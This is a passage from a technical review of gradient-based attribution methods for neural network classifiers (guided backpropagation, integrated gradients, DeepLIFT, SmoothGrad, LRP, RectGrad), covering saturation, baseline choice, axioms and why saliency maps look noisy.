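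For T, the opposition from h₃ is four times as strong. The raw gradient becomes (−3, −5), so raising either input now lowers the score. The masked attributions do not change, because the backward mask turns both −1 and −4 into 0. Guided backpropagation still gives x₁ an attribution of 1, which wrongly suggests that x₁ supports the class.

The missing evidence reappears if the method is applied to the difference between the logits. S − T equals 3h₃, so the signal reaching h₃ is now positive, and all three methods give (3, 3). Subtracting the two guided maps from each other would have given (0, 0). Raw gradients give the same result either way, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. This equality can fail when the backward pass masks negative signals, so comparing the masked maps of two classes can hide a difference that would appear in the map of S − T.

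### Lost evidence, for and against

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the evidence against an output disappears entirely. Their network is

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), f is 1, and it falls to 0 as x₂ rises to 2. The signal that reaches the ReLU around x₂ is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block it and give x₂ a score of zero. The same happens at every input. Shrikumar and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. Two surveys, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), also list the inability to show negative influence as a weakness of both methods.

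The masks can also remove evidence in favour of an output, which is harder to reconcile with the reason Springenberg and colleagues gave for them. A negative gradient does mark a neuron that lowers the target, but an input that turns this neuron down raises the target. A small network from Shrikumar and colleagues, which they use mainly to illustrate saturation, works this way:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

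At the input (0.2, 0.3), y is 0.5. Raising either input raises y by the same amount, so the raw gradient is (1, 1). But the signal reaching the ReLU on the backward pass is −1, so both masked methods block it and return (0, 0), giving no credit to two inputs that together account for the whole output. Real networks can contain many such double negatives because most layers have both positive and negative weights.

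How much it matters that these methods discard negative signals depends on what someone wants to know. Zeiler and Fergus picked images in which a hidden unit fired strongly and asked what pattern had excited it. Leaving out inhibition may be tolerable for that purpose. It can be a more serious omission when explaining a classification, because the classes compete and evidence against one of them can decide the result.

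Researchers soon put the methods to this second use. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, judged guided backpropagation the sharpest way to show which features mattered for a classification. They used it to compare four networks on photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle, and observed that the more accurate networks relied on more sharply focused features. Two photographs are weak support for this, and a more focused picture could also mean that guided backpropagation had masked out more of the evidence.

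Guided backpropagation remains in use, and some newer methods discard even more of the signal. *Region-Aware CAM* (2025), a method for finding defects in images, also removes small positive signals, on the assumption that they are mostly background noise. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) had proposed another thresholding rule, RectGrad, which includes guided backpropagation multiplied by the input as a special case. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to a classifier of heart recordings and describes the method as focusing on features that positively influence the network's activation. This description can be wrong. In the small networks above, x₁ got a positive score for a class it counted against, and two inputs that raised y got no positive score.

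Such errors may not be common in trained networks, where a class usually has its own pattern of positive and negative weights. But later work found more serious problems in practice. Nie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image regardless of the class being explained. Its output also barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, which Sarpong and Commey count among the strongest empirical objections to the method.

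## 2016–2017: Zero gradients on important inputs, and four corrections

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation altered the backward pass to get clearer pictures. Most of the methods that followed in 2016 and 2017 addressed a different fault of the raw gradient, which is that it can be zero for an input the output depends on. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable:

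f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Below x = 1, f(x) equals x. Above that, the ReLU is off and f stays at 1. If x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only input. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the raw gradient attributes none of that rise to x. The input has saturated, meaning it has already had its full effect.

Removing inputs one at a time can fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the earlier network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), y is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, because the other input alone keeps the ReLU's output at zero, and y falls to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0.

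### Saturation in trained networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested how common saturation is by gradually scaling the pixels of 30 random ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness. They used GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The probability of its top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most by about a fifth of full brightness. A probability has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 1, but the logits and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too.

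Their main example is a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The derivative may still have been correct, since it describes the effect of small changes and blacking out a region is a large one. But a gradient map can evidently be bright in regions the network does not need for its prediction.

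However, the output can be flat even when the gradients are not zero. As an image brightens from black, the slope of the output is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its final brightness, and the positive and negative terms can cancel. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) plotted the gradients for one image on the Inception-v3 network and found them well above zero long after the logit had stopped rising. The one-variable function is an extreme case. In large networks, the gradients at saturation may be nonzero but have little to do with how the score arose.

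### Four corrections, tried on one function

The simplest correction, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets gradient × input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In the example, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the product is also 0 and the method doesn't fix saturation. It can also give an input too much credit. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), another example from Shrikumar and colleagues, outputs only 0.1 at x = 10.1, but gradient × input credits x with 10.1 there and with 0 just below x = 10.

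Integrated gradients replaces the derivative at the input with the average derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 1. For a real network, software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points.

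Their 2016 paper applies the method to a language model that predicts the next word. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. Integrated gradients assigned "more" a score of 0.66, partly offset by negative scores for two other words. The raw gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. The software first runs the network on both the input and the baseline, which they call the reference, and records every unit's activation. On the way back, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input:

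(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′)) ÷ (z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the values the ReLU receives for the actual input and the baseline, respectively. In the example, z′ is 1 and z is −1, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their product is 1. Multiplying 0.5 by 2, the change in x, gives 1.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

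(1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is 1, the noise moves x from 2 to below 1 about 16% of the time. The slope is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the average slope is about 0.16. Smilkov and colleagues recommend less noise, with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. If x ranged from 0 to 2, that would give an average below 0.01. But they designed SmoothGrad mainly to remove speckle from gradient maps, so saturation is not an entirely fair test of it.

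| Method | Attribution for x | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | No |
| Gradient × input | 0 | Only in special cases |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 | Yes, unless the network multiplies units together |
| SmoothGrad | About 0.16 | No |

Integrated gradients restores completeness because adding up the slopes along a line recovers the total change in the output. DeepLIFT also restores it, because each ratio accounts for the whole change across its ReLU, but Ancona and colleagues found an exception in networks that multiply the outputs of units together, as some recurrent networks for text do. SmoothGrad does not restore completeness, because it only averages the gradient, and that average has no fixed relation to the total change in the output.

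With a zero baseline, gradient × input is complete in a ReLU network without biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles every logit, so the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input, and integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient × input. A network like this cannot saturate along that line, whereas the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) levels off because of its constants.

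Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how a method divides it among the inputs. The earlier network S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has no biases, so at (1, 2) integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores as gradient × input. Both give x₂ a score of 4, although removing x₂ alone raises S.

How much the corrections matter depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues used attributions to choose up to 157 pixels, about 20% of the image, to erase from a handwritten digit so that the network would classify an 8 as a 3 or a 6. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which led the researchers to conclude that saturation was not common on this data. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, did best. It treats positive and negative contributions separately and, unlike integrated gradients and the Rescale rule, divides the credit for min(x₁, x₂) equally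 between the two inputs.

Where saturation is common, it also affects integrated gradients. Miglani and colleagues split the line from baseline to image at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise. On average, Inception-v3 reached that point 28% of the way along. The rest of the line contributed only 10% of the rise because its large positive and negative attributions cancelled, but their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the first part. They were also noisier. Using only the first part made the pixel rankings agree modestly better with the effects of removing pixels. On Inception-v3, the researchers' measure of agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.28. However, the attributions from the first part add up to only 90% of the change in the output.

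### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients mainly by listing axioms, or properties that an attribution method should have. They pointed out that the raw gradient breaks sensitivity (a). It therefore also breaks completeness, because every complete method satisfies sensitivity (a). It satisfies the other four axioms, which follow from the definition of a derivative.

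| Axiom | Requirement | Raw gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. | Breaks it |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input. | Breaks it |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. | Meets it |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. | Meets it |
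| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. | Meets it |
| Symmetry | Features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores. | Meets it |

DeepLIFT is complete but breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

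g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give the same output. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the derivatives of the function as a whole. Whether DeepLIFT's result is a defect depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer might expect the explanation to change with the computation.

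Integrated gradients meets all six axioms. It is one of the path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics showing that only path methods always satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b), linearity and implementation invariance. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. But they acknowledge that averaging over several paths yields other methods that meet every axiom, including the cost-sharing method that splits the credit for min(x₁, x₂) equally. The axioms therefore single out integrated gradients only if one also insists on a single path. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements, so axioms cannot settle every dispute.

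### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that several of these methods differ less than their descriptions suggest. Their comparison included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to the weighted input each supplies. LRP repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and the quantity it divides is called relevance. The variant ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero.

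They proved that each method amounts to an ordinary backward pass with a substitute for the derivative at each activation function, followed by multiplication by the input or by its difference from the baseline. If a(z) is the activation function, the factors are:

Gradient × input: the derivative a′(z)

ε-LRP: a(z) ÷ z

DeepLIFT (Rescale): (a(z) − a(z′)) ÷ (z − z′)

For a ReLU, a(z) ÷ z equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient × input in a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the denominators include the biases. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved this in 2016. So ε-LRP also gives x a score of 0 in the saturation example.

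The equivalence fails for other activation functions. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, has a slope of about 0.25 near z = 0, but its value there is about 0.5, so a(z) ÷ z is about 50 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP did not produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches ε-LRP when the network has no biases and its activation functions pass through the origin, as ReLU does. An all-zero input then leaves every unit at zero, so z′ and a(z′) drop out of the DeepLIFT factor. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT therefore all give the same map. In a linear model, integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time also give this map.

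These results also qualify the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP breaks implementation invariance. Gradient × input satisfies implementation invariance, so in a ReLU network ε-LRP with the biases in its denominators does too. Their criticism must apply to a version of LRP that treats biases differently.

DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. In tests by Ancona and colleagues, it was usually a good and faster substitute, except in a recurrent network that multiplied units together.

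### Dependence on the baseline

A complete attribution divides up the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so it changes with the baseline. In the example, integrated gradients is complete with each of three baselines, but it gives x a score of 2 when the baseline is −1, 1 when it is 0, and 0 when it is 1.5, where f has already levelled off.

The usual baseline for images is black, so any pixel that is already black matches the baseline and scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. With a black baseline, its map could never highlight the ball. A white baseline would leave out the background instead.

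Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition rules out images such as a photograph with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance, which can also score near zero but whose contents could show up in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise meet both conditions equally well. Sundararajan and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this is only weak evidence that the attributions are faithful.

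The best reply to this objection is that a contribution has no meaning without a comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that the raw gradient is limited because it has no reference and describes only how the output behaves at one point. They advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. This advice works well when the user has a definite comparison in mind, but it helps less with photographs, where it is unclear what a missing pixel would look like. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, so researchers should report the baseline and path along with the map.

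Averaging over several baselines is another option, but it can bring back the saturation problem. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes averaging over baselines on the line between the original baseline and the input. This is equivalent to weighting gradients more heavily the closer they are to the input, where saturation is most likely. In the one-variable example, baselines spread evenly from 0 to 2 give x an attribution of only 0.25. This falls short of completeness by 0.75, which is the average output along the line minus the output at the original baseline.

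### Printing the image into the map

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the image, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the image's difference from the baseline, which is the image itself if the baseline is zero. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the multiplication makes maps sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the image. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and all have a gradient of 0.5. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the map has an edge in the middle even though the gradient is uniform.

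Both they and Ancona and colleagues give the standard defence, that the multiplication turns a sensitivity into a contribution. This seems right, but it also means that a map's resemblance to the photographed object is not evidence that the network used the object.

Multiplying by brightness also makes the early evidence for integrated gradients harder to interpret. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked tenth of the pixels in 150 images and found that the class score fell further when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients than by raw gradients. But the multiplication favours bright pixels, and blacking out a bright pixel changes the image more than blacking out a dark one, which may explain some of the advantage.

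### The constant-shift test

Computers can store the same image in different ways, for instance with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argue that such a choice should not affect an explanation. They trained a network on handwritten digits in the first encoding. They then made a second network for the second encoding, with the same weights but with first-layer biases that exactly cancel the shift. If m is the shift, the bias b of a unit with weights w becomes

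b − w·m

After this change, every unit in the second network has the same activation as in the first, and every prediction is the same.

Raw gradients pass the test because shifting an input does not change the slope. Gradient × input fails, as the one-variable function shows. At x = 0.5, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 1, so gradient × input gives 0.5. If every value of x shifts down by 1 and the bias compensates, the output and slope stay the same, but the input becomes −0.5 and so does the attribution. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changes in the same way, because zero in the new encoding corresponds to x = 1 in the old one.

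Kindermans and colleagues found that LRP with a zero reference point failed too. Integrated gradients passed if the baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts along with the images. SmoothGrad passed only when the method supplying its maps did. The researchers then chose a separate shift for each pixel so that gradient × input would show a hand-drawn cat, limiting each shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the explanations from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, although the predictions had not changed.

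This is a serious warning about hidden preprocessing, since someone could plant a misleading explanation without changing any predictions, but it is a weaker argument against baselines. If the baseline image undergoes the same shift as the input, including the cat, the difference between them stays the same, and integrated gradients produces its original attributions. The failures come from keeping the baseline at zero, or at a uniform value, after the shift has changed what those values mean. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to counter the shift, but caution that this would not protect against every transformation.

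Passing does not show much either. Guided backpropagation passes, even though it can give a positive score to an input that lowers the output. A method that returned the same picture for every image would also pass.

### New paths and new weights

Recent work on path methods mostly tries to reduce the noise that gradients accumulate between the baseline and the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the path. A straight path from the baseline brightens everything in the image at the same rate, including fine texture, which can produce erratic gradients. The new path uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into patterns, then adds them in order of how much of the difference each accounts for, largest first. Broad shapes therefore generally appear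 before fine detail.

The result is still a path method and still complete. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better test results than earlier path methods on several sets of images. The method gives up some symmetry, because two pixels with the same final brightness can reach it by different routes. They prove a narrower property, that the map rotates or reflects with the image if quarter turns and reflections make no difference to the classifier. They acknowledge that their mathematical justification for the path does not show that the attributions are faithful, and that the straight line has no such guarantee either.

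Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line but change how the method uses the gradients. At each step, it divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving pixel i, with gradient gᵢ, the share

exp(gᵢ²/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The shares add up to 1, so the method is complete. The constant τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A large τ gives nearly equal shares, which change little when the gradients fluctuate.

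Across eleven image networks, Myana and colleagues found that their method's maps were on average about 47 times as stable under small image changes as those of the next-best method. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, their method beat the strongest competing method by an average of only 0.44%. It usually did much better than standard integrated gradients on these tests, but so did an earlier method that also weights pixels by their squared gradients.

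Squaring the gradient provides some of the stability, but it has the serious drawback of removing the sign. When the output rises, every pixel therefore gets a positive share, including those that lowered it. In the network f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), the two gradients are 1 and −1 wherever the output is rising. Their squares are equal, so the method gives each input 0.5, whatever the value of τ. Integrated gradients correctly gives x₂ a score of −0.5, because x₂ lowered the output. Since exp(0) is 1, an input with no effect would also get a positive share, which violates sensitivity (b).

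## 2017–2023: Why gradient maps look noisy

The raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks speckled, with bright pixels beside dark ones and many bright pixels on plain background. Saturation can explain why a map misses an important pixel, but not why unimportant pixels look bright. In the 2017 paper that introduced SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the speckle might be accurate, because the network really depends on pixels scattered across the image, or might have a more superficial cause.

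Later papers proposed several causes, but they don't all use "noise" to mean the same thing. The word can refer to speckle, where neighbouring pixels in one map have very different scores; instability, where a pixel's score changes even though the image barely does; or disagreement between networks that differ only in the randomness of their training.

### Rapid fluctuation

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives are unstable. They added a tiny random disturbance to an image, then moved from the original to the disturbed version in small steps. The two versions look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for the one pixel they tracked changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

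A ReLU network's gradient changes only at the boundaries between its linear regions, so even this short path must have crossed some of them. On this view, the derivative at a single image depends partly on which region the image happens to fall in, so SmoothGrad's average over nearby images is more informative. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still gives this reason for using SmoothGrad.

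The plot covers one pixel in one image, and Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. They accept that SmoothGrad might clean up maps for another reason, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others. Their argument also has a gap, because a map can be speckled even when the gradient is stable. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, but if its weights alternate between 3 and −1 from pixel to pixel, its map is a checkerboard, which SmoothGrad would leave unchanged.

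### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically how gradients could become so erratic. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, not attribution. They began with untrained networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

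In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changes gradually, like a random walk, because units switch on one after another as the input rises, and each adds one random weight to the slope. With 24 layers, the slope at one input is almost unrelated to the slope at the next, so the plot looks like white noise.

Counting paths through the network explains how gradients at two inputs can be correlated. Each path whose units are all active adds the product of its weights to the gradient. In an untrained network, the weights are independent and average zero, so the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs can therefore be correlated only through co-active paths, whose units are all active for both inputs.

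Suppose each layer has N units, of which half are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, as if every unit tossed a coin for each input. Through L layers there are then (N/2)^L active paths for one input and (N/4)^L co-active paths for the pair. The usual way of initialising a ReLU network gives each weight a variance of 2/N, so the product of L weights has a variance of (2/N)^L. This gives:

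variance of each gradient = (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1

covariance of the two gradients = (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L

Since the variance is 1, the covariance is also the correlation. It is 0.5 after one layer and under 0.001 after ten.

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, which lets signals skip the layer. Signals from every input can take these skips, so the gradients for different inputs have more in common. In the simplest version, each extra layer multiplies the correlation between these gradients by 3/4 instead of 1/2. Most residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard range. If the network then shrinks what each layer adds, multiplying it by a factor β, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the model of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.7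 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1.

The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. As depth increased, up to 50 layers, the gradients for different images came to resemble independent noise much faster in networks without skip connections.

The theorem applies only to untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so paths may become correlated, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also assumes that only half of the units active for one input are active for the other, which fits two unrelated images better than the near-identical ones that Smilkov and colleagues compared. If 49% of the units in each layer were active for both inputs, the same calculation would give a correlation of 0.98^L after L layers, or 0.82 after ten.

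Papers on attribution often omit these limits. For example, Myana and colleagues say attribution noise comes partly from gradients that shatter, becoming more like white noise as networks get deeper, but they don't restrict this claim to untrained networks.

### Smoother activation functions

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the fluctuation hypothesis on trained networks. They trained networks that were alike except for how sharply the activation function bends. In place of the ReLU they used softplus:

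ln(1 + exp(kz)) ÷ k

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the slope of a ReLU jumps. The larger k is, the closer softplus comes to a ReLU.

To measure speckle, they split each gradient map into patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad patches to changes between neighbouring pixels, and averaged the frequencies, weighting each by the strength of its pattern. They did this for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In all four cases the average frequency rose with k. For one Imagenette network it was 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with k = 0.9, on a scale useful only for comparison. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286.

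This is the best evidence that the ReLU's abruptness causes much of the speckle, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and retrained the network. However, the main experiments used plain convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried to connect fluctuation to speckle. They argue that for images, where neighbouring pixels have similar values, a network with sharper transitions will have more fine detail in its gradient maps. Their proof treats networks as kernel methods, a simpler kind of model, and they warn that this can mislead, particularly about depth. In their experiments, depth had little effect on the amount of fine detail. This result does not refute shattering, which concerns gradients at different inputs rather than at neighbouring pixels. But if shattering were the main cause of speckle in trained networks,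 deeper networks should have had visibly noisier maps.

### Irrelevant features and RectGrad

Kim and colleagues, who proposed RectGrad in 2019, objected that nobody had properly tested the earlier explanations. They first tested the idea that the speckle is accurate. They replaced the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps had nonzero values on the patch, even though it was useless for the task. They concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful.

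The experiment shows that a bright pixel isn't necessarily useful evidence. But the gradient can still be correct, because a network can respond to an input that carries no information. If changing the patch changes the logit, the gradient should be nonzero. In a version of the experiment comparing several attribution methods, Kim and colleagues put the same patch in every image. Those pixels never varied during training, so nothing in training taught the network to ignore them.

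Kim and colleagues propose that noise appears because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. A pixel has a nonzero gradient only if at least one unit connected to it is active in every layer. If background features pass through the ReLUs as freely as object features, background pixels will have nonzero gradients too.

To test this, they marked the object in each of 100 correctly classified images and switched off activations in the network's intermediate layers. Switching off activations that belonged to the object hurt the correct class more than switching off those that belonged to the background. Yet the two kinds of activation seemed about equally common, a judgment they based only on inspecting the layers by eye. They left measuring the frequencies to future work.

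They also followed the gradient backward through Inception-v4, a large ImageNet network. In the upper layers, the signals for irrelevant regions could be relatively small, but they grew as the backward pass multiplied them layer by layer. RectGrad, the method they built on their hypothesis, stops this growth by removing weak signals at every layer instead of cleaning up the finished map.

Let a be a unit's activation, r the signal that returns to it, and τ a threshold. RectGrad passes on

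1[a · r > τ] · r

The product a · r estimates how much the unit contributes to the output. If the threshold τ is zero, the product exceeds it only when the unit was on and the returning signal r is positive, which is the guided backpropagation rule. If we add a tiny positive number to the activation a, units that were off can also count, which gives the DeconvNet rule. After the backward pass, RectGrad multiplies the result by the input and sets negative scores to zero.

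Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a layer that computes a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, where a₁ to a₄ are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table adds the older rules for comparison, with RectGrad's threshold set so that only one unit passes.

| Unit | Activation | Returning signal | Product | Raw gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
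| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

RectGrad keeps a₂, which raises the output most. It drops a₃, whose effect is five times as large, because that effect is negative. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that the network predicts the class with the largest logit, so the important units are those that raise that logit. This defence has the same weakness as the one for guided backpropagation, since evidence against a class can also decide the prediction.

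In practice they set the threshold τ separately for each layer, usually at the 98th percentile of the products. From about the 20th to the 80th percentile, the maps looked like those of guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, probably because most activations were zero, which made the threshold zero too. Above the 95th percentile, the map of a butterfly showed mainly the spots on its wings.

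RectGrad put much less of its attribution on the background than the other methods. It also performed best when Kim and colleagues erased pixels according to each method's ranking and retrained the network. In that test, raw gradients did about as well as a random ranking.

These results support RectGrad more than they support the explanation of noise behind it, because blocking nearly all of the signal at every layer would clean up a map regardless of what caused the speckle. But Sixt and colleagues later found that RectGrad's maps do not depend on the weights in a network's later layers, which is a serious fault in an explanation method.

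### Pooling and strides

Some of the speckle has a regular pattern. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) reported grid-like marks in maps made by backward passes and traced them to operations with a stride, or step length, of more than one pixel.

Suppose a layer slides a 3 × 3 filter across an image with a stride of 2. Along each row, pixels alternate between belonging to one filter position and belonging to two, so in two dimensions a pixel belongs to one, two or four. The gradient is therefore uneven even if every weight in the filter is the same. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example without overlap, in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform image with a stride of 2. Each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the rest get 1.

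The widely used residual networks ResNet34 and ResNet50 are an extreme case. Some of their layers use 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2, which skip three-quarters of the input positions. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that these layers send gradient back to only the remaining quarter.

Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole returning signal to one position in each window. Average-pooling would spread the signal evenly.

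In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) tracked the gradient through the layers of ResNet50 and found that high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, jumped at each max-pooling operation. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar pattern, so at least part of the cause is the architecture rather than what the network has learned. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients contained clearly less fine detail. They found similar results in VGG16, an older convolutional network.

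Pooling can also make a map unstable. If a window holds 7.0, 6.9 and two smaller values, a slight disturbance can make the second value the largest, which moves the whole returning signal to a different position. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a weather-forecasting network, where noise that changed the forecast by about 1% visibly moved the bright areas of the gradient map rather than just changing their brightness.

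When SmoothGrad then averages the noisy maps pixel by pixel, it smears the bright areas. Essafouri and colleagues instead compute the map that is closest overall to the noisy ones, measuring closeness by how far brightness would have to move to turn one map into another. They argue that transformers are vulnerable to the same problem, because a small disturbance can change which parts of the input the network attends to. They describe their analysis of the causes as diagnostic rather than formal. Their experiments concern weather, where shapes drift across a map, so results may differ for photographs.

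### Differences between training runs

In their 2023 paper on initialisation noise, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of the residual network ResNet18 on Imagenette, changing only the random initial weights and the random order of the training images. The copies were about equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same photograph could look quite different. For one picture of a golf ball, the bright areas of some maps hardly overlapped.

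To measure the disagreement, they computed the mean map μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score across the 30 networks. The signal-to-noise ratio is

‖μ‖ ÷ ‖σ‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For ResNet18, the average ratio was 0.59 on Imagenette and 0.56 on CIFAR-10. Across three architectures it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.59, the noise is about 70% larger than the signal. But the maps do have something in common, since 30 completely unrelated maps would give a ratio of only about 0.18 (1 divided by the square root of 30).

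Woerl and colleagues then trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST to see what affected the ratio:

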